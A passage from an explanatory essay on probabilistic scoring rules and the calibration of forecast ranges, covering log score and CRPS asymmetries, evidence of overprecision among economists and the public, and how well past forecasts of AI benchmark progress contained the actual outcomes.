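ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2

For s = 2 this is 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.318 nats. For s = 1/2 it is −0.693 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.807 nats. The penalty for halving the spread is about two and a half times the penalty for doubling it, because the narrow forecast assigns extremely low probability to outcomes that are actually ordinary.

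For the CRPS, Gneiting and Raftery give the formula E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread that the forecaster admitted to. The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with variance s² + 1, and the difference between two draws from the forecast is normal with variance 2s². The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average CRPS is

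[√(2(s² + 1)) − s] / √π

This is 0.564 for the correct forecast, 0.656 for s = 2 and 0.610 for s = 1/2.

| Reported spread | Cost under the log score | Cost under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct one | 0.807 | 0.046 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the correct one | 0.318 | 0.092 |

Under the CRPS, the penalty for doubling the spread is exactly twice the penalty for halving it. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that doubling has the larger penalty in every scale family, meaning a set of distributions that differ only by stretching. The penalty is the area under the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one. Swapping the two curves leaves that area unchanged, so reporting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 has the same penalty as reporting 1 when the truth is 2. That penalty is twice the penalty for reporting 0.5 when the truth is 1, because doubling both spreads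 stretches the axis to twice its length and so doubles the area.

No equally general theorem holds for the log score. Buchweitz and colleagues show that it penalises overstating the spread less than understating it for normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions. The same is true of the log-normal, a common right-skewed shape, if the spread is measured on the logarithm. The score penalises overstating the spread more for the inverse gamma distribution, and penalises both errors equally for the Cauchy, which has extremely heavy tails. AI timelines often have long tails, so a grader can't assume that the log score will penalise a forecast less for being too wide than for being too narrow.

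These results also depend on measuring errors in the spread as ratios rather than differences. When the correct spread is 1, the CRPS penalty is 0.028 for a spread of 1.5 and 0.046 for a spread of 0.5, so the penalty is smaller for being half a unit too wide than for being half a unit too narrow.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) reached other conclusions because it pairs errors differently. It adds some error to the true distribution to make one forecast and subtracts the same error to make the other. If the true chance of an event is 80%, the pair might be 90% and 70%. The Brier score gives each of these an extra penalty of 0.01. The CRPS also treats such pairs equally, because both rules square the error and lose its sign. The log score's extra penalty is 0.044 nats for the 90% forecast and 0.026 for the 70% forecast. The spherical score, a less common rule, penalizes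 the 90% forecast less. Buchweitz and colleagues find that the spherical score is neutral between doubling and halving a spread.

The two papers agree that the log score usually penalizes excess caution less than overconfidence. They differ on the other rules because they treat different pairs of errors as equal and opposite. Machete's pairs suit yes-or-no probabilities. For ranges, comparing widths by ratio seems more natural, since a typical overprecise forecaster gives intervals that are some fraction of the proper length. Machete also notes that when two forecasts are both too uncertain, the log score tends to be better for the less uncertain one, so the smaller penalty for caution is no reason to keep widening a range.

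### What happens to real rankings

To test whether these asymmetries affect rankings, Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten top forecasters from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub under both the log score and the CRPS. The Hub collected weekly predictions of deaths in each American state. The four forecasters with the widest forecasts each placed at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, and two places higher on average. The four with the narrowest each placed at least as high under the CRPS as under the log score, and 1.75 places higher on average. One team rose from sixth under the log score to second under the CRPS. The Hub's combined forecast came first under both.

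The same pattern appeared in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast retail sales. Buchweitz and colleagues could compare only the 50 best teams, whose forecasts the organisers had published. In both studies they also had to reconstruct full distributions from a limited number of percentiles, and the log score is sensitive to how they fill in the tails.

A third test, on 30 climate models, avoids comparing teams that differ in skill. Where a model's spread of summer temperature extremes was too wide, the test replaced it with one that was too narrow by the same factor. This lowered the average penalty under the CRPS for all 30 models. Replacing spreads that were too narrow with ones too wide by the same factor lowered the average penalty under the log score for all 30.

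Metaculus compared two versions of its crowd forecast on 88 resolved AI questions with dates or numbers as answers. One was the crowd median. The other gave more weight to people with good records and then made the result more confident. The two scored about the same on the CRPS, at 0.096 and 0.103, and both did far better than a flat forecast, at 0.172. The more confident version did clearly worse on the log score. One of the analysts explained that the crowd had already been overconfident on its worst questions, and that the log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS does.

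The CRPS and the log score also differ when scores are added up over several questions. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so a question on which people err by decades can outweigh ten on which they err by months. Buchweitz and colleagues show that a forecaster who skips the hard-to-predict questions can beat an equally good one who answers them all. Under the log score, stretching a question's scale adds the same amount to every forecaster's score, so the gaps between those who answered it stay the same. But skipping the question still improves a forecaster's average.

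### Widening for a world that may change

A forecaster's past errors show how wide the ranges should have been, but the future may be more or less predictable. Buchweitz and colleagues study a forecaster who knows the past spread exactly and expects the future spread to differ by an unknown factor, as likely to be larger as smaller. They ask whether a forecast with some other spread would do better than one with the old spread, and call such a change "hedging". (This is protection against a bad score, and has nothing to do with how the forecaster looks to others.)

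For normal and several other distributions, the log score rewards forecasters for widening their ranges when the spread is uncertain. Suppose a standard deviation of 1 is equally likely to double or halve. The average squared deviation is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, so the best normal forecast has a standard deviation of √2.125, or about 1.46. Reporting this instead of 1 improves the average log score by 0.19 nats.

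The CRPS also rewards widening here, although it is lenient towards narrow forecasts when the truth is fixed. The best spread to report in the same example is about 1.15. The penalty for reporting 1 is twice as large when the true spread is doubled as when it is halved, so guarding against the doubled spread helps more. Buchweitz and colleagues find that the CRPS also rewards widening for the exponential distribution, while the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score for continuous outcomes, rewards narrowing.

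A forecaster who thinks the spread may double doesn't fully believe that it is 1, so the wider range is closer to their full belief, and calling it dishonest would be harsh. The argument supports somewhat longer ranges for AI timelines than past errors alone would justify, provided that a less predictable future is at least as likely as a more predictable one. In this example the range grows by 15% to 46%, far less than the difference between Ruth's two years and Omar's 33.

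### An overconfident expert against a calibrated novice

Suppose Anita and Boris each forecast the dates of many milestones, and neither is too early or too late on average. Anita's errors have a standard deviation of 5 years, but she reports 2.5. Boris's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years, and he reports 10. Anita's honesty factor k is 0.5, and Boris's is 1. Her 80% intervals are about 6 years long and contain the outcome 48% of the time. His are about 26 years long and contain it 80% of the time.

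If a forecaster's real error is t and their reported spread is s, the average log score is ln s + t²/(2s²), omitting a constant, and the average CRPS is [√(2(s² + t²)) − s]/√π.

| Forecaster | Log score | CRPS (years) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anita, as reported | 2.92 | 3.05 | 22.2 |
| Boris, as reported | 2.80 | 5.64 | 35.1 |
| Anita, with her spread doubled | 2.11 | 2.82 | 17.5 |

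Boris wins narrowly on the log score, and Anita wins easily on the other two. She would have won on the log score too if she had reported 2.7 years instead of 2.5. Under the CRPS, overconfidence alone could not make her lose to Boris. Even if she named a single date with certainty every time, her average score would be her average error, 3.99 years, which is still better than his 5.64. Under the log score, a forecaster who did that would get an infinite penalty the first time a date was wrong.

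Both rules score the two forecasters correctly. Someone who will take the forecasts at face value and would suffer badly from a surprise has reason to listen to Boris. But a reader who can see the past record should choose Anita and double her ranges, because her forecasts then beat Boris's on every measure. Adjusting Boris's ranges would not bring his errors down to hers. Anyone who goes by width alone would pick Boris, who beats Anita's original forecasts only on the log score, by 0.11 nats.

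### Widening a forecast with the wrong centre

Anita and Boris were both right on average. Now suppose that a forecaster puts every milestone too late by an average of b years, and that the errors vary around this average with a standard deviation of t. The average squared distance between the outcome and the centre of the forecast is t² + b², so the average log score is

ln s + (t² + b²)/(2s²)

The derivative of the average score with respect to s is 1/s − (t² + b²)/s³, which is zero when s = √(t² + b²). That is the best spread for a forecaster who can't or won't move the centre. Their average score is then ln √(t² + b²) + 1/2, while a forecaster who removed the bias and reported a spread of t would get ln t + 1/2. The difference is ½ ln(1 + b²/t²), which is ½ ln 5, or about 0.80 nats, when b = 2t.

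For example, let the bias be 10 years and the other errors 5 years.

| Forecast | Reported spread (years) | Log score above the best | CRPS (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, not widened | 5 | 2.00 | 7.7 |
| Biased, widened | 11.2 | 0.80 | 6.6 |
| Bias corrected | 5 | 0 | 2.8 |

Widening removes 60% of the avoidable loss under the log score but less than a quarter of it under the CRPS. The widened forecast may also look better calibrated than it is. Its 80% intervals contain the outcome 81% of the time, so it passes a simple coverage test. But nearly all the misses are milestones that arrive before the interval begins, and 98% of milestones arrive before the forecaster's median date.

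Todd found that most people expected AI progress to be slower than it was in the 18 months to October 2026. A forecaster with this bias can pass the coverage test by widening the range in both directions and still be about ten years late in the typical case. A grader can catch this by recording how often outcomes fall before the median. If the forecaster doesn't know whether the bias is towards early or late dates, they can't correct it by moving the median, and √(t² + b²) is the spread that reflects their uncertainty.

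## Outside AI, are forecasters with wider ranges more accurate?

Economists and geopolitical forecasters have made predictions on many thousands of questions whose answers are now known, so researchers can estimate both k and t in the formula s = k × t for real people. Most of these researchers have studied whether ranges are too narrow on average, meaning that k is usually below 1. Even if they are, the advice to trust wide ranges is sound only if people who give wider ranges forecast better than people who give narrower ones.

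Every forecaster's range can be too narrow even when forecasters with wider ranges are less accurate. For example, if every forecaster states a range half as wide as their errors justify, the one with the widest range makes the largest errors.

### Are economists' ranges too narrow?

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected American economists' forecasts every quarter since 1968. For some variables, such as growth and inflation, the economists divide 100% probability among ranges like "0 to 1%" and "1 to 2%". Campbell and Moore analyzed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but were right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right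 two-thirds of the time.

Campbell and Moore also found little optimistic bias, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal. They split the data in two, explored one half and gave priority to results that also held in the other. More experienced economists were right more often, but their greater confidence offset the gain.

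If errors follow a normal distribution and each best guess lies in the middle of the economist's favored range, the gap between 53% and 23% implies a k of about 0.4. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed found a milder problem in the same survey in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). He divided each squared error by the variance the economist stated, so a calibrated group should average 1. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average was between 2 and 4. Because this is a ratio of variances, the stated standard deviations were about 50% to 70% of what they should have been. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average was below 1, so the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought.

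Del Negro's error bars are wide, so the overconfidence is statistically clear only for output growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, he can't rule out good calibration at any horizon. His data start in 1982 and so omit the 1970s, which Campbell and Moore include. He also had to turn probabilities for a few ranges into a full distribution, and he reports that the choice of method makes a big difference at long horizons. These choices may account for some of the gap between the two results, but they don't clearly explain why Campbell and Moore find severe overprecision overall while Del Negro finds none at short horizons.

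*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) traces biases in this survey to economists who trust their own private information too much. These economists resemble the forecaster in the toy weather model who treats a noisy reading as exact.

Del Negro's results suggest that k varies, since a multiplier that corrected the two-year forecasts would spoil the three-month ones. A reader therefore probably can't fix every range by multiplying it by the same constant. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jonathan Baron regards narrow ranges as a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though he says changing how people think about the question might help a lot.

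### Why people leave out their own ignorance

Someone may give a narrow range because they think the world is more predictable than it is, because they overrate their own knowledge, or because they know they could be wrong but don't widen the range to match. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments designed to separate these explanations.

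They asked about quantities that vary from case to case, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Someone who knew exactly how commuting times vary there could report that distribution. Everyone else should report a wider one, because their guess at the average may be wrong. For example, if commuting times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and someone's guess at the average has a standard error of 8 minutes, their forecast should have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²) = 17 minutes.

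In the first experiment, 594 people answered questions about commutes, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures by dividing probability among categories. Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated each answer was with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every category gets the same probability and 1 when one category gets all of it. The participants' answers averaged 0.435, close to the true distributions' average of 0.404, but given how often the participants favored the wrong categories, their answers should have averaged 0.238.

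Some participants also learned the median, such as the median household income in Cleveland. They placed their distributions more accurately than the others did but made them no narrower, so the widths didn't indicate which group knew more.

The second experiment, with 672 people, made the change in knowledge more obvious. Some participants learned the most common category for three questions but not for the next three. Losing this help had no measurable effect on how widely they spread their probabilities.

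The third experiment compared two questions that are easy to confuse. Some of its 960 participants picked the category they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. The rest estimated the share of cases in the most common category, whichever that was. Suppose someone knows that the most common category holds 40% of commuters and the others hold 15% each, and is 60% sure of having picked the right one. They should answer 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30% to the first question and 40% to the second.

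| Question | Average answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the most common category | 42% | 41% |
| Chance that a case falls in the category I picked | 41% | 28% |

People judged how much the world varies almost perfectly, but on average they made no allowance for having picked the wrong category.

When Soll and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their pick, the unsure ones did give lower chances, as they should. But those who felt very or extremely confident gave higher chances than the people who estimated the share directly. That is a mistake, because even complete confidence in the pick is no reason to go above the direct estimate. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two sources of uncertainty when they should add them. Only the participants who were "not at all confident" gave well-calibrated chances, which is one reason to trust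 people who sound unsure.

The participants were members of the public earning small bonuses, and Soll and colleagues leave open whether experts used to assessing risk make the same mistake.

### Does asking for a full distribution help?

Earlier work suggested that asking people for a probability for every possible outcome was an easy way to reduce overconfidence. The 90% intervals implied by their answers were wider and contained the truth more often than intervals that other people stated directly. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself was responsible, since someone shown eight boxes may put a few percent in each just because the boxes are there.

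Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Some people first gave a full probability distribution and others didn't, and then everyone reported their confidence in the same way. Giving a distribution usually made people more confident, though sometimes it made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident. They think it didn't because dividing up the probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

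In the second experiment, participants could take 20 cents or bet on their own prediction for a chance at 40 cents. Their willingness to bet was almost unrelated to the width of their 90% intervals, with a correlation of −0.05 for intervals they stated directly and −0.11 for intervals derived from their distributions. Simple confidence ratings predicted betting better, with a correlation of about 0.28. This is some evidence against reading width as a sign of doubt, but each person predicted only two football games, so the widths were probably noisy.

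Whether people's ranges are too narrow also depends on the percentage requested. A discussion under *The case for overconfidence is overstated* mentions unpublished findings that people asked for 20% intervals make them too wide. People may give ranges close to one comfortable width whatever the percentage, so some of the apparent overprecision in 90% intervals could come from not adjusting the width to the percentage. Collins (2018), in *The three faces of overconfidence*, reports a related objection that ordinary people never express confidence as intervals and may just be bad at an unfamiliar task.

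The heuristic also works for judging people only if the width of a person's ranges is fairly consistent. Li (2024) reports in a poster that overprecision may be stable across tasks, depending on how the researcher elicits it, but that different measures of precision agree less than they should. Comparing two forecasters' widths is therefore safest when both answered the same question in the same format.

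### Do economists who give wider ranges make smaller errors?

The Survey of Professional Forecasters meets that condition. The most confident economists stated a standard deviation below one percentage point for the next year's output growth in most years, while the least confident often stated more than two. These differences were larger than any change in the average standard deviation over time, even though that average doubled when Covid struck in 2020. Economists who gave narrow forecasts also tended to keep giving them.

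The narrow forecasters may have had better information, in which case they should have made smaller errors. Del Negro tested this in Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) by regressing the logarithm of each error's size on the logarithm of the stated standard deviation. A slope of 1 means that forecasts with a 50% wider spread have errors about 50% larger, while a slope of 0 means that width is unrelated to error.

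If k and t vary independently, this slope equals the share of the variation in width that comes from t. A slope of 1 would not show that the ranges are wide enough, because the slope could also be 1 if everyone's ranges were too narrow to the same degree.

| Variable | Slope more than a year ahead | Slope three quarters ahead or less |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Small, and indistinguishable from 0 | Indistinguishable from 1 |
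| Inflation | About 0.2 to 0.5 | Indistinguishable from 1 |

These estimates mix differences between economists with changes in each economist's forecasts over time. The advice to trust wide ranges concerns only differences between people, so comparing economists who forecast at the same date is the more relevant test. For output growth, that comparison showed no relationship at long horizons and a fairly close one at short horizons. For inflation, the relationship was weak at long horizons and close to one-to-one within two quarters.

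So economists who gave wider ranges tended to make larger errors at short horizons. At long horizons, the width of the range had little or no relation to the size of the errors, at least for growth.

The long-horizon result still gives the heuristic limited support. If two economists both make errors with a standard deviation of two points, but one states a spread of one point and the other states two, only the second is calibrated. Under the log score, the first does worse by an average of 0.81 nats per forecast. Readers who take ranges at face value should prefer the wider one here because it reflects the actual size of the errors, even though the best guess behind it is no more accurate.

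Drawing on earlier work by Patton and Timmermann, Del Negro suggests that the change with horizon arises because economists start from different models of the economy, which matter more the further ahead they look. Feedback may also play a part. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a lot of practice with prompt, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence, but people rarely get it. Economists learn within months whether a short-term forecast was too narrow.

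AI timelines are much longer than two years, so this pattern suggests that their widths reflect forecasters' honesty more than their knowledge. But that is an extrapolation from a survey of economists, who are all professionals with the same official statistics. People who publish AI timelines range from employees of AI companies, who can see unreleased models, to outsiders who have read a few articles. Differences in knowledge may therefore explain more of the variation in width among them than among the economists.

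### Experts and novices

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts with novices. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry, so each group served as experts on one set and novices on the other. This kept differences in age or education from being mistaken for differences in expertise.

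On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' intervals were narrower and centered closer to the correct answers. The closer centering raised their hit rate by about as much as the narrower width lowered it.

| Type of question | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' centers | Experts' widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | No clear difference |

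If errors were normally distributed, hit rates of 44% and 41% for 90% intervals would mean that k was about a third in both groups. Both groups gave ranges that were far too narrow, so an observer could fairly have told everyone to widen them. But on the percentage questions, an observer who trusted whoever gave the wider range would usually have picked the novice.

The results were different for the quantity questions, perhaps because the technology industry's numbers were so large. The true answers averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that students couldn't bring themselves to give wide enough ranges. In that case, knowing less led to larger errors but not to wider ranges.

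Other comparisons of experts and novices have had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of exchange-rate forecasts in which professionals made better point predictions than amateurs, but the two groups gave intervals of similar width, and their 90% intervals contained the true rate about equally often, between 40% and 56% of the time. In another study, graduate students of finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates. Professional auditors did much better when they estimated account balances. Their 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. However, the experimenters had given them detailed training beforehand.

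Some evidence links overconfidence with poor forecasting. In *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance*, Deaves, Lei and Schröder found that weak German stock-market forecasters tended to make extreme forecasts and to give intervals that missed the outcome more often. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a survey about Covid-19, found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within experts' 75% intervals. Laypeople were less accurate and even more overconfident, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

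The hit rates in these two results can't show by themselves that wide ranges deserve trust, because an interval may miss by being too short or by being in the wrong place. If a weak forecaster and a strong one both give ranges ten units long, the weak one will miss more often and count as more overconfident, even though the widths are the same. In this case, a large t and a small k offset each other.

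### What the best geopolitical forecasters did

Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. On yes-or-no questions like these, a probability near 50% is the equivalent of a wide range.

In *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, Moore (2013) praises these forecasters for admitting uncertainty. Little information leaked from Rome about who would succeed Pope Benedict XVI, so they gave the four leading candidates a combined chance below 50% until the question closed. On a question about Dmitry Medvedev's prospects in Russia, they began very unsure but moved close to zero after he signaled deference to Vladimir Putin at a couple of events. Because they adjusted their uncertainty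 to the evidence, they did much better on Medvedev than a forecaster who always stayed near 50%, even though that forecaster would have looked just as humble about the pope.

Accounts of the superforecasters, the most accurate people in the project, are consistent with this. Slate Star Codex's review of a book by Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, reports that skill at mathematics helped, but that Tetlock put most weight on a real understanding of logic and probability. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* adds curiosity, a habit of revising forecasts often but not too much, and open-mindedness, though an open-minded person may well reach a confident forecast such as 3% or 97%.

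### What rounding throws away

Many foreign-policy analysts would object to a figure like 3%, arguing that world politics is too complex for such precision and that numbers make guesses look more rigorous than they are. Vague wording can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

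In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether the precision made the forecasts more accurate. They rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 of the tournament's questions into the categories that intelligence reports use. These reports divide the probability scale into two parts when they use phrases such as "we judge", three when they use levels of confidence, and seven when they use the official list of probability terms.

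Rounding could have helped if people were overconfident. If events they give a 1% chance happen 7% of the time, moving those forecasts to 7% improves them. But if forecasters can tell a 2% chance from a 12% chance, rounding loses that information. The extra Brier penalty for reporting r when the true chance is p is (p − r)², which gives the total penalty for one event of each kind when both forecasts move to the middle of their category.

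| Number of categories | What 2% and 12% become | Average extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 101 (whole percentages) | 2% and 12% | 0 |
| 7 | 7% | 0.003 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.012 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.035 |
| 1 (always "50–50") | 50% | 0.187 |

In the real data, rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues found that this did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule. The ability to make fine distinctions was also not confined to people with particular levels of education or numeracy. Rounding reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse categories discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Friedman said the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

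The tournament results are evidence against treating a middling answer as the safe or modest one. Someone who answers "maybe" or 50% to every question about AI leaves out whatever they know about which events are likelier. The results are weaker evidence about dates decades away, because every question came from a tournament that lasted four years. Forecasters who can tell 2% from 12% for an event next spring may not be able to do so for one in 2045.

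## Did past forecasts of AI progress contain what happened?

Since 2021, several organizations have collected forecasts of AI progress whose outcomes are now known. Most were made one to three years ahead, and many predicted the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare models. These forecasts can't replace a record of AGI forecasts checked against outcomes, but they do show how often people's ranges for AI progress contain the actual result.

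A single miss doesn't show whether a range was too narrow or in the wrong place. Over many questions, outcomes fall above and below the ranges about equally often if the ranges are only too narrow, but mostly on one side if they are in the wrong place.

### A contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark on the forecasting site Hypermind. They gave full probability distributions, which the site combined into a crowd forecast.

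| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Image recognition under deliberate attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Two of the four outcomes were above their 90% intervals, which is a bad result. Narrow intervals were part of the problem, because Hypermind's form limited how far entrants could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, who forecast the same benchmarks, thought a less restrictive form might have brought the MMLU result inside his interval, but he doubted it would have done the same for MATH. A symmetric range around 12.7% that reached 50.3% would also have had to extend well below zero.

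The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on the day the forecasts came due. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If it had appeared a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When one paper can raise the best score by more than forty points, a good forecast has to be wide, with most of the extra width above the median.

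The following year's contest shows more clearly the difference between how wide a forecast is and where it is centered. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's crowd gave a narrow range for MATH that contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. Its median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%, so Hypermind's forecasters could have corrected the median using information available at the time.

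Steinhardt also compared forecasts for 2024 that AI experts and superforecasters had made in 2022 as part of a larger tournament. The outcomes weren't known yet, so he used Metaculus's newer forecast to estimate the chance that each group's 95th percentile would prove too low. For a well-placed 95th percentile, that chance is 5%. It was 25% for the superforecasters and 15% for the experts on MATH, and 50% and 30% on MMLU. The superforecasters did worse because their medians were lower, even though they left a wider gap between their median and their 95th percentile.

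A wider range did help when the medians nearly agreed. Steinhardt's median forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was 80.7%, and the experts' was 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, and this small difference cut the chance of a miss from 15% to 7%. He credits his practice at calibration for the difference.

Some of the experts' advantage may have come from timing. Minerva appeared close to the tournament's first deadline, and the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. At least one person who took part in both contests also had inside knowledge. They report staying out of the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score for months, which would have let them give a correct range only one point wide.

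### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The larger tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

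| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four errors were in the same direction. AI systems reached the gold standard at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025, and both groups had given this less than a 10% chance. That was earlier than the 10th percentile of either forecast, where the 80% interval begins. Moving the 90th percentile from 2040 to 2070 would have made either forecast look more humble without reducing the size of its miss.

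The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. On green technology they erred the other way.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which put them closer to the truth on both of these questions and further from it on all four AI questions. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

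On average, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not trend extrapolation. Many questions favored the algorithms because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers nuclear weapons and climate as well as AI, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

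### Errors that cancel out

Metaculus has a longer list of graded AI questions. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on the site and published an analysis in 2023, when 69 had clear answers. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and the analysis used the site's combined forecast when each question closed.

For each question, the analysis recorded the percentile of the forecast where the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of the outcomes below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. A cluster near the top means the forecasts were too low, and clusters at both ends mean their ranges were too narrow.

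Taken together, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread. But benchmark outcomes tended to fall above the median, while outcomes for computing power and the number of research papers tended to fall below it. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain that. The Metaculus crowd therefore resembles Hamill's imaginary forecaster, who passes a simple coverage test by erring high on some days and low on others. A forecaster who saw the results by category could have raised the benchmark forecasts and lowered the rest, but the pooled result alone gave no reason to change anything.

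Open Philanthropy's analyst was unsure what the forecasting errors on computing power and papers mean for AI. Several of the computing questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

The ranges also missed badly when forecasts were too optimistic. In those cases, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas good calibration would put four times as many outcomes in the second band as in the first. Either narrow ranges or a badly placed median could cause this. The average log score was 0.70, only modestly better than the 0 a flat forecast gets, while the average over all of the site's questions with dates or numbers was 2.17. About 30% of the AI forecasts scored worse than a flat one, and for those, at least, a much wider range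 would have scored better. Forecasts did no worse on questions with longer horizons than on those with shorter ones.

Some forecasters have also expected AI to move faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes progress from 2025 to 2027 in detail, with dated numbers. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. Later that year, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario gives its specific numbers without ranges, so its error is entirely in the pace it predicted.

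### Volunteers whose ranges were nearly wide enough

These results are mostly for crowds and groups. The best evidence about individuals' ranges comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, which asked what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a best guess for each question and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the answers with the outcomes.

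| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
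| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

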